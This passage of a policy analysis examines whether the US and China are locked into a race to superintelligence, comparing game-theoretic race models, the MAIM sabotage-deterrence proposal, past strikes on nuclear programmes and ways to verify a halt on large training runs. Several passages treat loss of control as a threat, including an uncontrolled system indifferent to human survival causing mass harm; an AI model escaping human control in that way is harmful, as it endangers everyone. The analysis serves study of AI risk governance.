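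The 15 per cent risk is also a rough choice. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* supports it with surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on this scale. Typical estimates for human extinction were nearer 5 per cent. But the model's results depend on how much racing adds to the risk, which estimates of the total danger from AI do not measure. The model also assumes that a state gains twice as much extra speed if it accepts twice as much risk. Raising the risk to 30 per cent lowers the first threshold to 0.58, because racing is more dangerous, but raises the second to about 21, because a careful state is less likely to beat a racing one.

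The paper describes σ as partly reflecting whether superintelligence is possible at all. But in its formulas one of the two states always wins, so σ only affects which one. If superintelligence may be impossible, the prize and the danger are both smaller, and the case for stopping depends on how much the research is worth in itself.

The model also assumes that both states agree on C. If two level states disagree, and A puts C at 3 while B puts it at 1, B will race whatever A does. A will then race too, because 3 is below the 8.86 it would need to pause while B races. One government that thinks the danger is small can therefore start a race that the other would rather avoid.

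The model has only two players and one decision, so it also omits some difficulties that a real moratorium would face. If each rival independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 90 per cent with one rival but only 59 per cent with five. As researchers make superintelligence safer over time, the chance of catastrophe may also fall below the level at which a pause benefits the state that pauses. Each state might then want to restart a little before the other, and if states expect this, the pause could be undermined earlier. An agreement would need a rule for ending the pause as well as one for starting it.

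### Why other models reach different results

Formal work on the race began with *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team in their model chooses how much safety to give up for speed. A team gets 1 if it builds AI safely and 0 if there is a disaster or a bitter enemy wins. Disaster is therefore no worse than defeat by such an enemy, so a team has less reason to be careful than in later models. The danger grows with the number of teams and the hostility between them. It can also grow when teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can work out how many precautions to drop to get ahead. By this reasoning, inspectors could make a race more dangerous by revealing which state was ahead. This is less of a worry if they reveal only whether each state has stopped.

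Katzke and Futerman assume that states want only to survive, and conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Dominating the world is worth little more to such a state than being safe, so G in the simplest test is close to 0, and even a small chance of catastrophe makes a pause worthwhile. An offensive realist would object that the most powerful state is the safest, which would make G large again.

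Katzke and Futerman warn of loss of control and of a war to stop the project. They also warn that even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners could destroy the political system of the state that built it, because the few people who controlled it could overpower everyone else in the country. They therefore doubt that an American victory would preserve liberal democracy, the usual reason for wanting one.

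Their illustrative payoffs are R=10, T=2, P=1 and S=0, which mean a state should hold back if it is more than 11 per cent confident that its rival will too. This fits their argument that verification can be far from perfect. But their assumptions can imply a much higher figure. Suppose defeat is as bad as extinction, as in their example, and each state has an even chance of winning a race. If the winner has a 10 per cent chance of disaster, a state needs to be 82 per cent confident before it holds back. If war, loss of control and political collapse together raise that chance to 40 per cent, the state needs to be 43 per cent confident. So good verification matters less only if the race is very dangerous even for the winner.

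Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, model the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In the model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace, and one of them is certain to build AGI. The first to do so gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still wins with probability x, which is below one half. The result is a prisoner's dilemma if

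(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the left side is 2. With these values, when c is 1, the payoffs are T=7, R=6, P=5 and S=3, which is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 3, the payoffs are R=6, T=5, P=3 and S=1, which is a stag hunt. In the stag hunt, a country should keep to the baseline if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will.

However large c is, mutual acceleration is stable in this model. Once one country accelerates, both bear c in full, so the other loses nothing more by accelerating too and improves its chance of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gets a different result at high C because a careful state can still avoid the catastrophe by winning, even when its rival races.

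Abraham and colleagues also model a race that lasts many rounds, in which countries profit from ordinary AI before AGI arrives. Suppose AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year and each country chooses one pace and keeps to it. With c at 3, accelerating alone leaves a country 1 worse off when AGI arrives, because T is 5 and R is 6. But if accelerating alone also earns it an extra 0.12 a year, it can expect to gain 1.08 over the roughly nine years before then. That is more than the loss, so it should accelerate. A country that fears AGI could therefore still race towards it for modest profits from earlier systems.

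*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a RAND model in which cooperation between the United States and China brings the most economic growth, but each state's dominant strategy is to sabotage the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated play or the possibility of striking first makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control. Cooperation in the model therefore depends heavily on shared danger, which the first versions leave out.

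| Model | Important assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Racing to the Precipice* | Disaster is no worse than defeat by a bitter enemy | Close rivals give up safety for speed |
| Katzke and Futerman | States want to survive, and racing is very dangerous even for the winner | Stag hunt |
| Abraham and colleagues | Somebody will build AGI, and one country's haste endangers both equally | Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt, but mutual racing is always stable |
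| Root | States can sabotage each other, and shared dangers come in last | Mutual sabotage until shared dangers are large |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Catastrophe can be worse than defeat, and a careful state can still win | Any of four worlds |

These models take the prize and the danger as inputs rather than measuring them, so their conclusions depend on a government's own estimates. A government that puts D at half of G will reasonably reach a different conclusion from one that puts it at 99 times G.

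### Racing to gain a safety lead

Some people see the danger of losing control as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States should get well ahead of China and then "cash in" part of its lead by slowing down to make superintelligence safe. It could then use its strong position to set up international safety rules.

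The model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* partly supports him. If both states race, the chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and is careful while the laggard races, the chance falls to about 6 per cent, because the leader usually wins. With a lead of 0.5, it falls below 1 per cent. A state that cannot trust its rival is therefore much safer with a large lead than with a small one.

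But the lead can also make mutual restraint harder. When C is 3 and neither state leads, both may pause, which reduces the chance of catastrophe to zero in the model. Once one has a lead of 0.2, the other is certain to race. Trying to gain a lead may therefore prevent a mutual pause, so it makes sense mainly if such a pause is unachievable anyway.

A state's lead also gives it only limited time for safety work. If making superintelligence safe took an extra year, the American lead, which ChinaTalk estimates at six to seven months, would run out first. Katzke and Futerman add that a rival could erase the lead at little expense by stealing the finished model. While the race continues, companies also have less time for safety research and more reason to keep their results secret.

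Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner also assumes too much about what the United States would do with its lead. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, then either frighten China into accepting its rules or disarm it without suffering unacceptable damage. It would also have to want to slow down, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be under control. A government that had just won a race by moving fast might also find it hard to stop.

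They propose that rivals share safety research even without any other agreement, because no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. For a similar reason, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But safety research could also weaken the case for a pause. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state does better to build than to keep the pause once research has cut the probability of catastrophe from 15 to 5 per cent. Both states would then be safer than in a race at the old level of risk, but less safe than if both had stayed paused.

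James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute argued in October 2025 that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". He pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. If the United States paused and China kept building, the United States would receive S, the payoff for holding back alone, and in most of the models it would usually do better by racing. But this is an argument against pausing alone. Alibaba's plans are a reason to doubt that China would stop under a mutual pause, and so to demand proof, but they do not show that China would prefer to race if the United States stopped.

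### How large is the winner's advantage?

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give the first state that builds it complete dominance over the rest. According to Katzke and Futerman, the system would have to increase that state's military power very suddenly, since otherwise rivals could catch up or intervene. It would also have to defeat rivals' nuclear deterrents, for instance by finding their submarines and mobile missiles or by stopping every missile they launched.

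According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argues in his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. A brilliant design also has to go through procurement and production before it becomes a weapon. In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the winner's advantage because spies could soon pass the winner's technology to its rivals. Their argument is stronger if the system is software that a thief can copy, and weaker if it lets the winner act decisively within weeks.

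If the sceptics are right, racing is much less attractive. With σ at 0.1 and a 15 per cent risk, neither of two evenly matched states would race against a careful rival if W were below about 0.39, even if catastrophe were no worse than total defeat in a winner-takes-all race. However, governments act on how large they believe the advantage is. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state that wrongly fears losing its deterrent could still be quick to attack in a crisis.

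If the winner's advantage is smaller, the danger may be smaller too. If submarines can hide from a state with superintelligence, they can probably hide from a superintelligence that no state controls. Fearon is also sceptical about the danger, and asks how anyone can usefully define something that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine.

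Katzke and Futerman make the same connection in the other direction. They argue that a system powerful enough to defeat a nuclear-armed state would be disastrous if it escaped control, and that the sudden progress needed for a decisive lead would leave little time to learn how to control it. So if G is large because the technology is overwhelming, D and q are probably large too.

Superintelligence could become more dangerous without giving a state an equally large advantage over its rivals. An engineered disease would be of little use to a state that wanted to conquer and govern its rivals, but a system indifferent to human survival could do enormous damage with one. The case for a pause is strongest if superintelligence could cause that kind of harm and rivals could quickly copy any advantage it brought. A state has the strongest case for racing if it could use superintelligence to disarm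 a nuclear power and still rely on it to obey.

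## Could the threat of sabotage or attack hold rivals back?

The threat of sabotage could probably slow a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, but it is unlikely to stop a determined rival unless the two sides also agree on what each may build. Threats still appeal to realists because a state can make them without trusting its rival or waiting for it to sign an agreement.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

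The best-known proposal of this kind is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and because nobody could verify it. They think states will break any treaty not backed by a threat of force.

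Their argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the United States makes a bid for superintelligence. If it loses control of the system, China's survival is in danger. If it keeps control, China's survival is still in danger, because the United States could then dominate it.
2. China therefore prepares to disable the project. Its options range from spying and covert sabotage to open attack and wider hostilities. The United States prepares to do the same to China.
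3. Each government expects the other to disable any bid before it is complete. A bid would cost a great deal and bring no lead, so neither makes one.

The result is a stalemate that postpones superintelligence without a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research on their own and design their successors. They think this is how a state could suddenly pull ahead and how it would probably lose control.

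They add several conditions for keeping the standoff stable:

- Both governments know what would provoke sabotage and how the responses would escalate.
- AI projects stay vulnerable. States agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty kept the superpowers open to retaliation.
- Large data centres stand far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.
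- Governments can tell a dangerous project from ordinary AI services, if necessary by inspection.
- Terrorists and reckless regimes, which threats may not deter, cannot get large numbers of AI chips.

The Cold War comparison is partly misleading because, as Mazarr objects in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, mutual assured destruction rested on retaliation, while MAIM requires states to be ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept the difference and say that MAIM only has to work for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify. But the threat of sabotage stops working once the rival has finished, so a government that suspects a project is nearly complete has to act quickly or not at all. Schelling and Halperin worried about this kind of time pressure.

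### Does the threat meet the requirements of deterrence?

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tests the proposal against a checklist from deterrence theory. Broadly, a state needs a red line its rival can recognise, a way to detect a violation in time, a threat that would work, and a credible willingness to carry it out. The rival must also weigh costs and benefits.

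A nuclear attack clearly crosses a red line, but companies automate AI research gradually. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, ask at which point China would act. MIRI adds that drawing the line at fully automated research would be dangerously late, because a decisive weapon might soon follow. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do.

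Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections leave months or years between a recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that a red line need not be precise. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. This is a good argument for tolerating some vagueness, but a rival might not notice when a laboratory's AI systems stopped needing human researchers, while everyone would notice a national blackout.

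Detection is a further problem. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI points out that this is circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish violations it cannot see, and it needs inspections to see them. It could threaten something else the rival values, but the rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

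An earlier commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" (quoted by Mazarr), with each side scrutinising the other almost to the point of paranoia. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that spies can easily get into most AI companies and the largest data centres are hard to hide. Both points are fair, but misreading a project will have worse consequences for a government that has promised to sabotage dangerous ones early.

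### How often would sabotage have to succeed?

Sabotage may only delay a project, since developers can return to an earlier copy of a model or move their work elsewhere. Abecassis reports that in tabletop exercises the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other, and both programmes continued more slowly. He had never seen sabotage or even physical strikes halt AI development in these games, though he admits the sample is small.

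A simple calculation shows why delay may not be enough. Suppose a successful bid is worth V to a state, and sabotage stops the bid with probability f. If the bid fails, the state loses K compared with never having tried. The threat deters the state if fK is greater than (1 − f)V, which means that

f > V/(V + K)

If a rival would gain as much from completing its programme as it would lose from having it sabotaged, both compared with halting voluntarily, sabotage has to succeed more than half the time to deter it. If the gain is ten times the loss, sabotage has to succeed more than about 91 per cent of the time. Rehman and colleagues argue that the loss is close to zero, because a state that halts its programme loses it just as surely as a state whose rival destroys it. If so, even a state that expects sabotage to succeed nine times out of ten might as well continue.

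A state can raise K by also threatening the rival's other assets. MIRI thinks MAIM would have to rely on such threats, which are more likely to escalate into war than threats against the project alone. Hendrycks and Khoja think K is higher than the critics suggest, because a state that races under threat must spend heavily on protecting its project. They add that threats can be useful even if they fail to stop a race, because a rival might choose less dangerous research methods to avoid sabotage, or reveal its intentions by ignoring repeated warnings.

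The saboteur also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite essentially the same vague nuclear threat as a success, and if it protects the American power grid, it may protect American data centres too.

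Most governments still treat training an AI model as legitimate business and an attack on a data centre as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change once officials understand the stakes. They argue that a bid for total dominance is itself an act of aggression, so sabotaging it would be self-defence. MIRI asked in April 2025 why, if the logic of MAIM already applied, nobody had seen threats or sabotage beyond export controls. Successful covert sabotage might go unnoticed, but then it would not deter anyone.

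### Would a nuclear power go to war over AI?

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence invites preventive war if the racing states are right about how powerful it would be. A state that expects its rival's system to defeat its nuclear deterrent has to stop the project before completion, since it will be unable to resist afterwards. It might hope that a limited attack would not escalate. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the states that fell behind regularly entered direct military conflict.

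They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and each has a drawback:

- China does not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it is not racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
- The United States hides its progress. This is unlikely to work for a project that needs so much energy, equipment and staff.
- China believes it may win. That would require a very close race, which would leave no time for safety work.

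Better protection against theft does not solve the problem, because China would have more reason to attack a project it could not steal from.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would go that far. Officials have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might also fail to eliminate the rival's programme. The leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either starting a war over apparently harmless research, citing Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash's 2025 RAND working paper on preventive attack. Still, they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

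Whether an attack makes sense depends heavily on the evidence that a rival's project will succeed. Suppose Chinese leaders consider American domination and nuclear war equally bad, see a 20 per cent chance that an American project will lead to domination, and think an attack would halve that chance. Attacking then makes sense only if it adds less than 10 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. If new evidence raises the chance of domination to 80 per cent, the limit rises to 40 points. Doubts about superintelligence may therefore prevent war today, but they would offer little protection once the technology had been shown to work.

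Mazarr does not expect such a moment to come, because he thinks superintelligence will emerge in many small steps and in some fields long before others. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that one country will get far ahead. But even the present American lead of about six months would matter more if research accelerated. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development tenfold. At that rate, six months would yield roughly five years of progress at the old pace.

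Countries outside the race could be dangerous too. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leading countries' projects or stealing their models.

### What strikes on nuclear programmes have achieved

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making material for bombs, and that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a determined secret weapons programme. Iraq turned to enriching uranium, which it could hide more easily. It still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991, so defenders of the raid can say that it delayed an Iraqi bomb. But the war and the inspections that followed did far more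 than the raid to end the programme.

Force seems to have worked better in Syria, where Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in 2007. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor, but the country had relied on North Korean help and fell into civil war four years later.

Iran could rebuild because it had its own engineers and had learned to make centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In April 2021, days after an explosion at its Natanz plant that it blamed on Israel, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, much closer to weapons grade than before.

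In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its scientists, and the United States then bombed the three most important sites. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme, while the Pentagon estimated that they had delayed it by up to two years. The strikes badly damaged Iran's known facilities, but they also left other governments knowing less about what remained. When the war began, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran then restricted international inspections, and at the end of 2025 inspectors still could not verify where that uranium was.

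Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. However, the United States and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which none of these three countries could do. An AI model is also easier to save from an attack than a centrifuge plant, because engineers can copy it.

In other ways, AI projects are easier to set back. Only a few factories make the best chips, so a state might wait months or years to replace any that were destroyed. It could build underground, as Iran did with its Fordow plant, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars.

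### Threats as a route to an agreement

Some researchers at RAND would rather make sabotage pointless. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict through resilience. The idea follows Schelling and Halperin, who wanted missiles that could survive a first strike. But if both countries hide and scatter their data centres, it will be harder to verify compliance with a later limit on AI or to stop a project that has become dangerous. Mazarr can accept these drawbacks more easily because he does not expect a sudden breakthrough.

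Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They think states will want the benefits of more capable AI and will open their projects to verification so that rivals have less reason to sabotage them. Hendrycks and Khoja add that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a halt unless they could detect and stop violations.

Sabotage could strengthen an agreement where ordinary retaliation is too slow. In the earlier example of a decisive breakout, a state gained by cheating if its chance of permanent victory was above about 44 per cent. Suppose the chance is 60 per cent, but sabotage would stop half of the breakouts that would otherwise succeed. The chance then falls to 30 per cent, and a self-interested state does better by keeping the agreement.

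MIRI wants much earlier red lines, such as limits on making advanced chips or on gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Rivals could monitor these limits more easily, but they would prevent advanced AI development altogether. In practice, the limits would be close to a moratorium enforced by threats. A rival would have little reason to accept them unless they also applied to the state making the threats, and the two governments would have to negotiate the details.

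Threats also work only if the rival believes that compliance will spare it. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to hold another round of nuclear talks. A government that expects an attack whether or not it holds back has little reason to sign an agreement and strong reason to hide its programme.

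## Could a halt to advanced AI be checked without exposing military secrets?

Rivals could probably verify a halt to large-scale AI training without learning many of each other's military secrets, but they would first need several years to build and test the monitoring equipment. They would struggle to detect small hidden groups of chips or research that needs little hardware. Better algorithms would make both more dangerous each year.

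A halt has to limit something that inspectors can measure. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what a system can do are imprecise. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that governments might ideally approve each system on evidence that it is safe, but nobody yet understands AI safety well enough to do this. Most proposals therefore limit the computing power that developers use to train a model. That power comes from specialised chips, which inspectors can count.

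### Two tests for a dual-use technology

In a chapter of the Perry World House volume on the AI race, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe ask whether an outsider can tell a technology's civilian uses from its military ones, and how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors can easily tell a warship from a cargo ship, so they do not need to look inside either. Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are harder to tell apart, but the technology is found at only a few specialised sites, so a visit to a power station reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

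AI would be hard to check without exposing secrets, for two reasons. First, the same software can manage deliveries or coordinate a swarm of armed drones, and an army might switch it from one use to the other in hours. Second, companies and armed forces use AI for so many purposes that an inspector could learn a great deal about how they operate. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control. They think inspectors would have to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the systems, and that an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would therefore fail.

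Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" in which the leading states and companies would keep military AI recognisable rather than limit AI. They could, for instance, mark it cryptographically, run it on distinct chips or keep it on separate networks. Countries that wanted military AI or protection from a member would have to follow the same rules. Companies might join to win government contracts. Vaynman and Volpe note that policy has separated similar technologies before. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way, but by the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened silos and left the rockets above ground.

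An obvious weakness of the cartel is that a state hiding a military system would leave the mark off. The cartel also would not stop a civilian company from building superintelligence. A halt avoids part of the problem because it applies to large training runs whatever their purpose. Inspectors would need to know only whether someone was training a very large model, not whether it was for logistics or targeting. But they would still have to watch chips that armies and intelligence agencies use for secret work.

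### What rivals could see

| What to check | From outside | On site | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | The few companies that can make them | Inspectors follow each chip from the factory | Chips that someone diverts on the way |
| Existing chips and data centres | Large buildings, power use, company records | Inspectors count declared chips | Small clusters in ordinary buildings |
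| Large training runs | Very little | Cameras, sensors, repeats of declared work | Runs on undeclared chips |
| Research that needs little hardware | Publications and hiring | Interviews and whistleblowers | Ideas and small experiments |

New chips are the easiest to track. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think no state could now secretly build a factory for the best AI chips. If tracking failed, governments could halt production altogether.

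Existing chips are harder to find. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. From public sources it traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the large data centres it has identified hold only 15 per cent of the total. It attributes another 1.12 million chips to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Intelligence agencies can presumably find more, but small sites leave fewer traces for them too.

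According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Cooling equipment makes these buildings identifiable. Satellites may miss smaller data centres.

A much smaller site could break a strict limit. Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's arithmetic steps). About 400 H100 chips, running efficiently, could reach that limit in a month using less than half a megawatt. A hidden site with 9,000 could do 23 times as much computation in the same time. That is nearly eight times what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train V3, one of the stronger models of 2025. If developers learn to train one model across many small data centres, a state could also divide a large secret project among several ordinary buildings.

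Checking chips is easier once inspectors know where they are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) identifies more than 20 methods, including sensors that measure how much work a chip does. One of the simplest is to connect the chips with slow cables. With the techniques of 2025, chips have to exchange data much faster to train a model than to run a finished one, so chips connected by slow cables can run models but not train them. Like the sensor at the Soviet missile factory, this check reveals very little else, because inspectors can examine a cable without reading the data passing through it. Better methods of training over slow connections would weaken this check. As a last resort, inspectors can check that the chips are switched off.

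Of the activities a halt would cover, research on algorithms leaves the least visible evidence. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But a government can keep research involving that many people secret for years, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed.

### Proving compliance without showing the data

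Vaynman and Volpe's objection is weaker if a state can prove what its chips did without showing anyone the data. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) think this is possible but that the methods are not ready. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. For AI in weapons, they expect verification to remain limited even then.

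Some of the tools already exist. Leading AI chips have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. Devices attached to the network around the chips might take as little as several months to design and install, although nobody has tried this at scale. Building new safeguards into the chips would take several years and probably require help from companies such as Nvidia and Huawei. Each government would also have to make sure that the new circuits could not be used to spy on it, which is very difficult because inspectors cannot fully examine an advanced chip without destroying it.

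One arrangement that Harack and colleagues describe would work as follows:

1. Devices in country A's data centre produce a short code from the data that passes through them. Country B receives the code but cannot work out the data from it.
2. A later brings the original data to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
3. A computer there calculates the code again. If A has altered the data, the codes do not match.
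4. The computer tests whether A's work followed the rules and reports only the answer. B can keep parts of its test secret, so A cannot prepare for them.

The neutral data centre would ease the trade-off between transparency and security. In the earlier example from Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal failed because A needed a 67 per cent chance of catching a violation and B could not safely allow more than 50 per cent. If the data centre let B safely allow 80 per cent, the deal would become possible.

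The technology has passed only a modest trial. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, in which organisations jointly inspected a program and ran it on private data from more than one of them. Harack thinks current confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models. But its designers did not build it to resist a great power, and he would not rely on it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. So for now, Vaynman and Volpe are right about military data centres. The neutral data centre also does not help B find chips it doesn't know exist.

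### One draft treaty

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think superintelligence built with today's methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last decades. The United States and China would lead it through a council in which each has a veto, and a technical body would run the inspections.

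| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with advance approval and approved methods |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored sites |

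Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Within 120 days, each country would have to move all larger clusters to declared sites and register the location, type and number of the chips. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count until inspectors had certified their destruction. Other inspectors would track new chips from the factory, and the council could cap production to prevent stockpiling.

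Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each medium-sized training run in writing, at the site. The country being inspected would show the technical body all the code and training data under supervision, and inspectors could not take storage devices away. Sensitive sites could have more automatic checks and fewer foreign visitors. Sensitive information could still leak despite these protections, and Scher and colleagues list this among the plan's drawbacks.

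The draft also restricts research that would lead towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them, which gives them a reason to join. Members would answer violations first with diplomacy and sanctions. If those failed, they could disrupt the offending project after a dispute process meant to prevent unnecessary action. This resembles the threat of sabotage in MAIM, except that both sides would have agreed in advance on what was forbidden.

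The draft's main weakness is that it leaves little time to respond to a violation. At the speed assumed earlier, a declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a banned training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, and a run a hundred times larger in about 12 days. A government that expelled its inspectors would therefore make substantial progress on banned training before sanctions had any effect. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and their factories might lengthen a breakout to a decade or more. They kept the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and rely on monitoring and the ability to disable data centres quickly.

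They also admit that the limit of 16 chips would be hard to enforce. They think a site with 10,000 chips is probably fairly easy to find, but it is unclear whether this holds for 1,000, and finding a site with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. They chose 16 because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the banned level of training, assuming algorithms stay the same.

### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

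A cap on computing power limits what a model can do only as long as training methods don't improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year, then after three years a permitted training run can achieve what would have taken 27 times (3 × 3 × 3) as much computing power at the start. If they become six times as efficient each year, the figure is 216 times. The table applies several rates to the MIRI draft.

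| Efficiency gain per year | Value of a permitted run after three years | Cap needed to keep the limit as strict | Time 16 H100s need to match an original 10²⁴ run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| 2.25 times | 11 times | 8.8 × 10²² | 64 days |
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 6 times | 216 times | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3.4 days |
| 9 times | 729 times | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 1 day |

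At the faster rate in the example above, six times a year, the cap would soon have to fall below 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft begins to require approval. A hidden project that needs 10,000 chips today would need 46 after three years at that rate, and 370 at the slower one. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as projects shrink. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones hold up better.

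Estimates of the actual rate vary widely. Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3 per year, from research published in 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a factor of about 6 by comparing models' test results with their release dates and the computing power used to train them. For the models with the most efficient methods, it estimates about 9, with a plausible range of 3 to 40. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how much extra computing power alone improves a model.

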